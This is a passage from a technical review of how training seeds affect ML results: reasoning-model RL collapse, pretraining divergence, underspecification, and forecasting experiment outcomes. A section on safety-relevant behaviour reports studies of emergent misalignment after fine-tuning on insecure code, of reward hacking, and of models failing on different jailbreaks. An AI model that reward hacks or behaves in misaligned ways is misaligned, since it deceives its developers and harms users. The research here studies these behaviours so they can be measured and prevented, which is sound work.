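Another experiment used the majority vote as the reward for reinforcement learning. Three runs received identical data in the same order and looked almost the same in the first round. All three then collapsed into endless repetition, one after a single update, one after two and one after three. The collapse was more predictable than its timing, although three failures out of three are consistent with a true failure rate as low as 37%.

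Someone forecasting from the training signal alone would have expected one of these runs to go well. Between two updates, the majority vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% and the vote became more unanimous, but the share of test answers that ran into the length limit also rose, from 47% to 96%.

### Training seeds and sampling seeds

Papers on reasoning models often report results over several seeds without making clear what the seeds control. The seeds may be training seeds, which affect the model that training produces, or sampling seeds, which determine the answers a finished model gives on a test.

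Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine finished models 20 times each to study the effect of sampling seeds. They found that a model's score on AIME 2024 could vary by up to 15 points. They describe spreads of 5 to 15 points as standard deviations, but the upper figure is more likely a range, because independent answers to the test's 30 questions cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model, they measured a spread of 4.8 points around an average of 28.7. One model's score also differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters.

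Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using at least ten sampling seeds on small tests. They applied this standard to models that other groups had trained from R1-Distill with reinforcement learning, and most showed no significant improvement. DeepScaleR was an exception, scoring 37.0 on AIME 2024 and also improving on other tests. Reinforcement learning worked more reliably on models that had not already learned from a stronger model's reasoning.

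Ten sampling seeds measure one finished model well, but they do not show what its recipe would produce next time. If *s* is the standard deviation from sampling and *m* the number of times each model takes the test, the standard deviation of a new run's average score is

√(σ² + s²/m)

As a rough illustration, if *s* is 4.8 (from R1-Distill) and σ is 2.5 (from the three self-trained models on AIME), a new model's score has a standard deviation of 5.4 points when tested once, 2.9 when averaged over ten tests, and 2.5 with unlimited testing. DeepScaleR's improvement is therefore good evidence about that model, but only another training run could show whether the recipe reliably produces it.

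### Reinforcement learning at large scale

Large reinforcement-learning runs can be much steadier. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing recipes and combined the best choices into one called ScaleRL. They describe the share of problems solved, *R*, after an amount of compute *C* by an S-shaped curve:

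R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C₀/C)ᴮ)

*R*₀ is the starting score, *A* is the curve's ceiling, *C*₀ is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and *B* is the steepness. The curve was fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model. When extended to 100,000 GPU-hours, it closely matched the results.

Three independent runs of ScaleRL gave a margin of error of about ±0.02, or two percentage points, on the ceiling *A*. That is small enough for important changes to the recipe to stand out. For example, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The added precision reduced the rounding mismatch between the program that generates answers and the one that computes updates.

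The results are this steady partly because Khatri and colleagues tested on 1,000 problems with 16 answers each, so random sampling adds at most 0.4 points of noise. They also gave longer runs only to design choices that stayed stable, after some of those they tried became unstable at about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Their results therefore show that stable recipes are predictable, but don't help much in predicting whether an untested recipe will be stable. Three good runs also can't rule out occasional failures, since a recipe that fails 20% of the time has a 51% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

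### Divergence as a probability

Pretraining can also fail outright, as the two bad Pythia runs suggested. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, mixed random tokens into the training text to find out when this happens. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. They trained a model with 1.3 billion weights four times on text with 15% random tokens, changing only the seed, and two of the four runs diverged.

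An average final loss would be a poor summary of a recipe whose runs either succeed or diverge, so each setting was run with 20 seeds to measure the share that diverged. For a model with 540 million weights, this share rose from zero at 30% random tokens to 100% at 70%. Larger models diverged more often, and adding layers increased the risk more than widening them. A 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs with only 5% random tokens.

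Even 20 seeds give only a rough estimate of the risk of divergence. The 35-layer model diverged in 3 of 20 runs, which is compatible with a true risk between 3% and 38%. No run on clean text diverged at any size, but for a single size that result is still compatible with a risk of up to 14%. A company planning one very expensive run would want a much tighter limit.

Measurements early in training can narrow the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest value in the attention calculation at step 1,000 of 20,000. With noisy data, at least one run diverged in every setting where this value exceeded about 1,800. Some runs above that threshold stayed stable, so it is better at identifying risky recipes than at identifying which runs will diverge. QK-layernorm, which normalizes the vectors that attention compares, prevented every divergence, even with 70% random tokens. Knowing whether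 a recipe includes it would help a forecaster far more than knowing the seed.

### Five runs of a computer-use agent

In another experiment, Sahu and Pandey tried to correct a mistake that their agent made on a copy of a job-search website. The agent treated the filter for remote jobs as already on, so it never clicked it. After training, they measured how often the agent made the right click in new situations. The rates in five runs were 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76.

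The mean is 0.53, but no run came within 0.2 of it. Sahu and Pandey found that the results of ten runs fitted two groups better than one, with about 40% of runs near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80. The evidence for two groups is only suggestive. A test for more than one peak gave a *p*-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and with only five runs it gave 0.38.

A draft of their paper reported 0 correct clicks out of 14 and concluded that training could not correct this mistake, but they withdrew the claim after the repeats. They also estimate that if σ is around 0.3, comparing two single runs would make a real improvement of 7.7 points look like a decline 33–44% of the time.

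The choice of training data contributed more to these differences than the training seed did. Sahu and Pandey collected three separate datasets from the agent's own attempts and trained with eight seeds on each. The choice of dataset accounted for 48% of the variance on this task, and the seed alone for about 10%. They attribute much of the rest to nondeterminism. With only one run for each pairing of dataset and seed, that portion would also include cases where a seed works well with one dataset but not another. The minimum prediction error is therefore lower for a forecaster who can inspect the collected data than for one who knows only how the researchers plan to collect it.

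### Sudden abilities and the share of lucky seeds

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and researchers call them emergent. One explanation is that a model needs a certain size to learn the ability. Another is that all-or-nothing scoring hides gradual progress. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue for a third explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They propose that each training run either learns the ability or doesn't, and that the share of random seeds that lead to success rises gradually as models grow.

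Researchers usually train one model per size, which can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose the chance that a run succeeds is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing model sizes. With one run at each size, there is a 54% chance that the smaller models all fail and the larger ones all succeed, which looks like a sudden jump at a size that is partly determined by luck.

Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add long numbers, using 200 seeds for each size to see the whole distribution of results, and tested them on longer numbers than those in the training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that could not. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually. But the smallest models never succeeded, and the successful group appeared abruptly once models had enough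 layers. There therefore seems to be a minimum size for success, though it can be well below the size at which most runs succeed.

They found similar groups in a pretrained Qwen model with 500 million weights. They made 80 versions of the model by replacing some of the weights nearest its output with random values, then trained each one further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most versions scored near zero. At 10%, some stayed near zero and others reached at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher. The higher-scoring versions had mainly learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so this is not yet evidence about sudden gains in reasoning.

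These groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the answers instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain them. But the distribution of ordinary training loss across runs had a single smooth peak, so a forecaster could predict the next run's training loss well and still not know whether the model will have the ability. We don't know whether the same happens in frontier models, because nobody has published enough repeated runs at that scale.

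### Forecasting a coin flip

Suppose a risky recipe succeeds half the time, scoring 80 when it succeeds and 10 when it fails. Its average score is 45, with a standard deviation of 35. A steady recipe always scores 50.

| Question | Risky recipe | Steady recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 45 | 50 |
| Chance that one run reaches 40 | 50% | 100% |
| Chance that one run reaches 60 | 50% | 0% |
| Expected best score of three runs | 71 | 50 |

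A forecast of 45 for the risky recipe has the smallest possible expected squared error, but it will be wrong by 35 points every time. Adding the standard deviation would further mislead readers who assume a bell curve. They would expect a third of runs to score between 30 and 60, where none do, and 16% to score above 80.

The average is useful when many runs count equally. The mean score of 20 risky runs will typically lie within 8 points of 45, and a researcher who wants the highest average should choose the steady recipe. The probability of success is more useful to someone who needs one good model, because it implies that three runs have an 87.5% chance of producing at least one success and five runs a 97% chance. It can't determine whether the next run will succeed, and its expected Brier score is 0.25, the lowest possible for an even chance. A team that can do three runs and recognize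 the best one should choose the risky recipe, while a team with a single run and a required score of 40 should choose the steady one.

A researcher can calculate the average score from the success rate and the typical scores of successful and failed runs, but can't work out the success rate from the average alone. If a change to the risky recipe raises its average from 45 to 52, the success rate may have risen to 60%, or successful runs may now score 94. In the first case the researcher has made training more reliable, as Mosbach and colleagues did for BERT, and in the second the recipe produces better models when it works.

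## Models with equal scores that behave differently

Two models trained with the same recipe can have the same test score and still behave differently in situations the test doesn't cover. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data.

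Underspecification is a separate problem from seed noise in a score. A recipe's score on its usual test may have a σ close to zero, and so be easy to forecast, while some other behaviour varies widely from run to run. The reverse happened in the Greek fine-tuning runs from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where accuracy varied but the language and length of the reasoning stayed stable.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

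Suppose a model has to recognize a target object by its color, *A*, and its shape, *B*. Each feature is +1 if it matches the target and −1 if it doesn't. In the training data the two always agree, and the correct output equals both. The model computes

aA + bB

and starts from random values of *a* and *b*. Because A and B are equal in every training example, the output is (a + b)A, and any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. The gradient is also the same for both weights, so each update changes them by the same amount. Training brings the sum to 1 but never changes the difference a − b, which stays where the seed put it.

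| | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights *a* and *b* | 0.3 and −0.1 | −0.2 and 0.4 |
| Final weights *a* and *b* | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Error when color and shape agree | 0 | 0 |
| Output for the right color and wrong shape | 0.4 | −0.6 |

Both models score perfectly on the ordinary test, so the score doesn't vary with the seed. But the first model accepts an object with the right color and the wrong shape, and the second rejects it. More training examples of the same kind would not change this. If the seed draws both weights from the same bell curve around zero, each outcome has a probability of 50%, so a forecaster who knows the training recipe can predict the score exactly but can only guess whether the model will follow color or shape.

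Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) give a real example of this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 100 agents with different seeds to reach a yellow line in a small maze, then replaced the line with two new objects. Given a yellow gem and a red line, most agents went to the gem, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Most agents found their way through the maze as well as before.

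The split comes mostly from which color channel each agent uses to find the line, rather than from a disagreement about color and shape. The agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. When agents had to choose between a red line and a green line on a black background, they split roughly evenly. Their preference for red or green explained 56% of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line.

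### Changing only the seed

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in systems close to practical use. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the same recipe several times, changing only the seed or another small detail.
2. Check that the models score about the same on the standard test.
3. Run *stress tests*, which probe behaviour that the standard test doesn't measure. A stress test may compare subgroups, use data from a different setting, or alter an input to see whether the output changes.
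4. Check whether the models differ by more than luck with the test items would produce, and whether the standard score predicts which ones do well.

For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common classifier, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of images. The table shows the mean accuracy and standard deviation across runs, in percentage points.

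| Test images | ResNet-50, mean | ResNet-50, standard deviation | BiT, mean | BiT, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 75.9 | 0.11 | 86.2 | 0.09 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet (everyday objects in unusual positions and places) | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

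The ResNet-50 runs varied about 22 times as much on pixelated images as on the standard test. If chance acted independently on each of the 50,000 images, it would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points, so these networks do differ in how well they handle pixelation. The spread on the standard test was no larger than chance would produce, which agrees with Jordan's later finding that real differences appear mainly on images unlike the training data. BiT's much larger training set raised accuracy on every stress test but did not remove the differences between runs.

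The medical results are weaker because D'Amour and colleagues had only ten runs of each system. One system detects eye disease from retinal photographs. Its performance varied more between runs on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test (*p* = 0.007). Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras but not for the new one. The other system's accuracy at classifying skin conditions varied more than chance would suggest for one of four skin types (*p* = 0.03). Across four comparisons, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

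For language, the researchers pretrained BERT with five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times. On a task that involved working out which person a pronoun refers to, all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed in how much they relied on stereotypes about who holds which job. This reliance, measured as the correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation, ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of model.

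The last case was a system that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, trained on data from 703,782 patients. Fifteen models, with five seeds for each of three network types, scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the standard evaluation, where higher is better. D'Amour and colleagues then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant. These details mostly reflect hospital routine, so the changes should barely affect a model that relies on the patient's physiology. Instead, scores fell and varied more between models. Two models that differed only in their seed each changed many of their decisions, mostly at different points in the patients' records. The two could therefore give quite different results at a hospital with different routines.

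### BERT runs that agree on the usual test

McCoy, Min and Linzen had already found a more extreme case in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, and pairs of runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average.

The models were then tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to show whether a model relies on shortcuts. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". A model that accepts any conclusion made of words from the first sentence will get this wrong, although this shortcut works well on the training data. On pairs with the subject and object swapped, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

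The models' results were fairly consistent in five of the six main categories of HANS, so a researcher who had tested only those would have concluded that the runs behaved alike. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up analysis which found that the models that used syntax and those that used the shortcut lay in separate low-loss regions, another example of runs that fall into two groups.

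McCoy and colleagues started all their runs from the same pretrained weights. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, repeated the pretraining with 25 seeds. The models' accuracy on a pronoun test was 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, but the correlation between their gender associations and real employment figures ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with a single BERT could have concluded that this recipe produces almost no gender bias or a great deal of it. Some of the range is measurement error because the test covers only 60 occupations, but Sellam and colleagues found that the pretraining seed also contributed substantially.

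The same pattern appears when models are tested on longer inputs than they were trained on. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), some of the ten runs learned to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, but accuracy varied greatly between seeds. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained models with five seeds to add numbers of up to 16 digits, alongside related tasks with up to 32 digits. Accuracy on addition was stable across seeds up to 16 digits but highly variable from 17 to 32. *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (Goo, Yun and Jung, 2026) trained a small network to keep a running total on sequences of up to 40 numbers. On sequences of 80, seven seeds averaged 69% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

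### Safety-relevant behaviour in newer models

Newer language models, which are much larger than BERT, can also differ in ways their standard scores don't show. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* tested whether a short first stage of training on artificial bracket sequences helps models with 3 billion weights. Across three seeds, the stage raised the benchmark average by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but its effect on a separate grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. With only one seed, the researchers would still have found the benchmark gain, but they could have concluded either that the stage helped with grammar or that it hurt.

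The most direct evidence on safety comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds for each, and fine-tuned the same models on secure code for comparison. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another model graded the completions from 0 to 10 for how well they fitted human values. The table shows how much lower the grade was after training on insecure code.

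| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven other models | Not significant | Not significant |

Schreiber and Goldstein count only the first two models as consistently affected. For the next three, a researcher would have reported the problem after running one seed but not after running the other. The two runs may still have behaved similarly, because grades fell with both seeds and a result can narrowly miss significance. Two seeds are also too few to estimate σ. The second seed was worse for all five models, which would happen by chance one time in 32 if the seed's effect were independent across models. The seed may instead have given all five models the same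 unfavorable order of training examples.

The experiment also shows that a task score can level off before other behaviour stops changing. With the first seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps, when its other behaviour was still normal. It became misaligned later. The last safe checkpoint for Qwen3-235B was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

Refusals can differ between runs too. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset, and gave them all the same safety training. Which harmful requests a model refused depended much more on the pretraining run than on the dataset. A developer who retrains a model with the same recipe therefore can't assume the old safety results still hold.

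Some evidence suggests that chance has less influence on some kinds of misbehaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for models that had learned a narrow harmful task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. This suggests that the training data may largely determine a model's broader behaviour once it has fully learned the task, although the search may have missed such models. The result is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's safe checkpoints, because most of those came before the model had fully learned the task.

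### What a forecast of the score leaves out

D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that a perfect forecast of a run's standard score would help little in predicting its accuracy on stress tests. Among their 100 BERT models for sentence inference, the rank correlation between the standard score and accuracy on HANS was 0.07. For most other stress tests it was below 0.2, and the highest was 0.43, for text with spelling errors. If these figures are treated as ordinary correlations, knowing the standard score exactly would still leave a prediction error of √(1 − ρ²) times the original spread, the same formula as for the test runs discussed earlier. That is 90% of the spread for spelling errors and more than 99% for HANS.

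These correlations apply to runs of one recipe. The standard score can be more informative for comparing different recipes. For example, BiT beat ResNet-50 on the standard test and on every stress test in the table. A forecast of the score may therefore help a researcher choose the recipe that is more robust on average, but it can't identify which of that recipe's runs will be robust.

Other behaviour has to be forecast separately, and some attempts have worked well. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) predicted which questions would lead to harmful answers after narrow fine-tuning. They used only the original model's internal representations to measure how close each question was to the training data. Closer questions led to more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

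*SimHack* (2026) forecasts, before training starts, when a model will begin reward hacking, which means earning high grades in reinforcement learning without doing what the developers intended. The method captured how the onset shifts with model size, learning rate, the number of answers per problem and the order of the problems. *SimHack* recommends using it to compare the risk of different training recipes rather than to predict every detail of a run.

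Both methods forecast behaviour that someone had already identified as a concern. They also predict the behaviour a training recipe tends to produce, so variation between seeds still limits how well they can predict a single run.

### Can better data settle the behaviour?

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) defines the "underspecification gap" as the difference between the information in a dataset and the information a model needs to do the task as desired. One view is that underspecification is just a sign of careless training, and that researchers should give the model the missing information.

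In the example with color and shape, adding one kind of training example makes every seed learn the same rule. If the data include an object with the right color and wrong shape, and the correct output is −1, then a − b must equal −1. Since a + b must equal 1, the only solution is a = 0 and b = 1, which is the shape rule.

Sellam and colleagues continued pretraining their 25 BERT models on text in which they randomly swapped male and female pronouns. The average correlation with employment figures fell from 0.42 to 0.26, while accuracy hardly changed. But the correlation still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4 across seeds, so the new data reduced the average bias but did not make the bias of a single model predictable.

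The researchers also had to know in advance that gender was the problem. Teney and colleagues argue that more data from the same source won't help, because features that always occur together will continue to do so. Researchers need data from different settings, or examples that deliberately separate the features, but they have no obvious way to separate features if nobody has noticed that they occur together.

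### Can more tests find the differences?

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for each application. These are a good way to handle known risks, because a developer can test every finished model and discard those that fail, without having to predict how the seed will affect a model's behavior.

Stress testing is less convincing for unknown risks, because passing one test is weak evidence of passing another. Among the 100 BERT models, results on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated. An overall misbehaviour score can also hide differences between models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in 8 models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in different ways. The study compares models and datasets rather than seeds, but comparing seeds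 by a single rate would have the same problem.

The measured misalignment rate also depends on the choice of questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original study of emergent misalignment found a rate of 20% on eight questions that its researchers had picked for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Rare behaviour is hard to find even with a good test. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one of them was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, a researcher who trains ten agents has a 98% chance of not seeing one.

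### Can constraints rule out the wrong rule?

Researchers can also restrict what a model learns. D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the inputs to the kidney-injury system, and it performed just as well on the standard evaluation. A restriction therefore need not reduce accuracy when the training data support several equally good rules.

Teney and colleagues developed a more general method, which trains several models together and penalizes them for relying on the same features. For each input, it computes how strongly the output responds to each part of that input. This gives a vector *g* for each model, and the penalty for two models is the squared cosine of the angle between their vectors:

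cos²(g₁, g₂)

In the color and shape example, the vector consists of the weights *a* and *b*. The two models in the first table have a penalty of 0.37, which would fall to zero if, for example, one model used only color and the other only shape. Another penalty keeps the models sensitive to changes that occur in natural images. Without it, the first penalty could be low just because the models react differently to meaningless patterns of pixels.

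The researchers used this method on questions about photographs and obtained three models that gave the same answers to most training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the image. The method can therefore reveal an ambiguity that ordinary training hides, but it can't identify the right model. Teney and colleagues conclude that accuracy on familiar data isn't enough to do so without further assumptions, so someone has to supply expert knowledge or data from the new setting.

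A constraint may also make runs more alike without making them correct. Goo and colleagues added a component that adjusts their network's memory updates based on earlier ones. On sequences of 80 numbers, this cut the standard deviation of accuracy across runs from 22 points to 8, but average accuracy rose only from 69% to 71%, and the network still failed on much longer sequences.

Stopping training early is a simple constraint that can prevent emergent misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein found a checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. The safe stopping point varied between models and seeds, so a developer would have to test for misalignment during each run, and could test only for misbehaviour that someone had thought to measure.

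## How close current forecasters come to the floor

In TasteVal, the best AI models predict the results of small machine-learning experiments with about twice the error that training noise alone would cause. TasteVal measured this floor by repeating some of the experiments. Other forecasting studies ran each new experiment only once, so they can show which forecaster is better, but usually not how much room for improvement is left.

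### The TasteVal prediction test

Jaffe and Sherburn took their questions from experiments that AI models and human experts had proposed in the main part of TasteVal. They kept those that the coding agent had carried out successfully and whose descriptions did not refer to other experiments, then sampled 1,173 of them, spread over 120 attempts at four tasks. A forecaster reads the task, the description of the new experiment, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt, then predicts the new experiment's score.

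The tasks use different units, so the researchers divide each error by the average change between consecutive earlier scores in that attempt. Suppose the earlier scores were 3.50, 3.40 and 3.44. The changes are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07, so a prediction that misses by 0.035 has a scaled error of 0.5. Scaled errors above 2 count as 2 so that a few very large misses don't dominate the average error.

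| Forecaster | Average scaled error |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last score | 0.608 |
| Repeat the best score so far | 0.561 |
| Best current models | about 0.41 |
| Oracle that knows each experiment's true mean | 0.211 |

The figure of 0.41 follows from Jaffe and Sherburn's statement that models have closed half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.211. Models have closed 43% of the gap if it is measured from the better of the two simple rules.

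The oracle's error comes from the 24 repeated experiments described earlier, six from each task. If the results follow a bell curve, an average error of 0.211 corresponds to seed noise with a standard deviation of about 0.26 on this scale. Two runs of the same recipe would then differ by about 0.30 on average, nearly a third of the usual change from one experiment to the next.

The models' error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted an S-shaped curve to this decline and projected that models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030 (95% interval October 2029 to December 2031), when their error would be about 0.25. But they fixed the lower end of the curve at 0.211 instead of estimating it from the models' results. This assumes that forecasters can approach the floor, so the curve is not evidence that they will.

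### What the floor leaves out

0.211 is a lower bound, because it leaves out differences between the programs that the coding agent might write for one description. TasteVal's rules make some of these differences unavoidable, because a monitor rejects descriptions that dictate code or low-level optimizations, though it also rejects descriptions so vague that the agent would have to make research decisions.

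The true floor lies above 0.211 by an amount that depends on how much variance these differences add to the training noise. The table does not account for the cap on large errors.

| Variance between programs, relative to training noise | Floor | Share of the gap already closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 50% |
| A quarter as large | 0.24 | 53% |
| Equally large | 0.30 | 64% |

In the last case, no forecaster working from descriptions could reach the error of 0.25 that the trend predicts for 2030.

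Nobody has measured this variance for TasteVal, but a similar study suggests that chance has little effect on the outcome for most descriptions. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had two models, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, each write programs for the same 66 ideas. The two programs got exactly the same score for 25 ideas. For 58 of the 66, the scores differed by less than a quarter of the standard deviation of outcomes across ideas.

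The other eight ideas show how large differences arise. Some left a choice open, such as which extra data to use, so the two models in effect ran different experiments. In other cases one of the two programs failed, for example by cutting training short at a time limit it had set itself and submitting a trivial prediction. If TasteVal is similar, ambiguity adds almost nothing to the floor for most experiments and a lot for a few. Ambiguity could also be more common in TasteVal, because Bansal and colleagues required their ideas to name specific models, features and settings.

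The estimate also has smaller weaknesses. It comes from 24 experiments, and less stable training recipes may be noisier, which would make the estimate too low for them. If the results are skewed, the estimate is also slightly too high, because its oracle predicts the mean, and predicting the median would give a smaller absolute error.

### Which problems reinforcement learning will fix

Duan measured the noise ceiling for a very different kind of forecast, predicting which mathematics problems a model will get better at through reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the ceiling for the average gain over independent runs was 0.90. It was almost the same for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, even though that model had already been trained on long reasoning texts before reinforcement learning.

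| | R1-Distill-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 5 | 8 |
| Problems the original model rarely solved | 156 | 249 |
| Ceiling for the average gain | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Ceiling with separate tests of the original model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Share of a single run's variance common to all runs | 28% | 36% |
| Share from sampling answers | 5% | 7% |
| Remainder | 67% | 57% |

The fourth row corrects for an error that makes runs seem to agree more than they do. A run's gain on a problem is its success rate minus the original model's. If the original model scored low by chance when Duan tested it on a problem, every run's gain on that problem looks too large. Measuring the gain of each run being compared against a separate test of the original model removes this shared error and lowers the ceilings.

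For both models, most of what happens in a single run is specific to that run. Some of this comes from differences in training data and algorithm rather than from seed noise. Finding out how much is chance would require repeating one of the recipes with several seeds and measuring how much the gains on each problem vary.

Current predictors miss most of the explainable variance even in the average gain. Duan tried the original model's success rate, the probability it gives to a correct solution, a larger model's success rate and several other signals, alone and combined. The best of them captured 30% of the explainable variance for R1-Distill and 24% for Qwen2.5-Math. The same signals captured 54% and 58% when used to predict the final success rate instead of the gain, because a model's final ability depends heavily on its starting ability. A study that reports only forecasts of final scores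 can therefore overstate how well its forecaster predicts the effect of training.

Models that other groups had already trained contained much of the missing information. Duan held out each run in turn and predicted its gains from those of a single run from another group. The correlation was 0.52 for R1-Distill and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-Math, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the other signals combined. Using separate tests of the original model lowered the correlations to 0.37 and 0.28, still above the best single signal's 0.28 and 0.21. One model's gains do not predict another's well. On problems that both original models sometimes solved, their average gains had a correlation of only 0.25.

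### Forecasts without a measured floor

Bansal and colleagues tested forecasts of the scores that 288 ideas would produce in eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. For each competition, three AI models started from a middling solution, proposed changes and implemented them. The researchers asked for improvements half the time and for plausible changes that would make the score worse the other half. Five models then received the task, the current program and its score, the idea and the exact code change, and predicted the new score. Excluding failed runs and unusable predictions left 269 ideas.

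| Model | R² | Direction of the change right | Slope of predicted against actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

Here R² is the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes. Opus 5.5's predictions left 51% of the variance unexplained. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of this a perfect forecaster could explain, because they ran each idea only once.

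One result per idea is enough to estimate the total variance V + σ², but not to separate the differences between ideas (V) from the noise (σ²). If noise makes up 5% of the total, the ceiling on R² is 0.95, and Opus 5.5's R² of 0.49 is about half of what anyone could achieve. If noise makes up 40%, the ceiling is 0.60, and Opus 5.5 has reached 82% of it. The 269 results are consistent with both cases. Repeating even a few dozen ideas, with a new seed each time, would distinguish them. Rerunning the existing programs unchanged might show no noise, because the identical scores from separately written programs suggest that many of them fix their seed.

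Comparing forecasters gives some information about the floor without repeated training runs, because variance that one forecaster explains can't be noise for another with the same information. Opus 5.5 reached an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments, so noise probably makes up little of the variance there. On classifying leaves, GPT-6 Astra reached only 0.02 while Opus 5.5 explained at least 43% of the variance, so much of what Astra missed was predictable. More reasoning also raised the R² of Opus 5.5 from 0.35 to 0.49 over all tasks. These comparisons are rough because each task has at most 36 ideas, and they can't show how much of the variance that every model missed is noise. On identifying dog breeds, for example, Opus 5.5 reached 0.39, and the rest of the variance could be predictable, noise or a mix of both.

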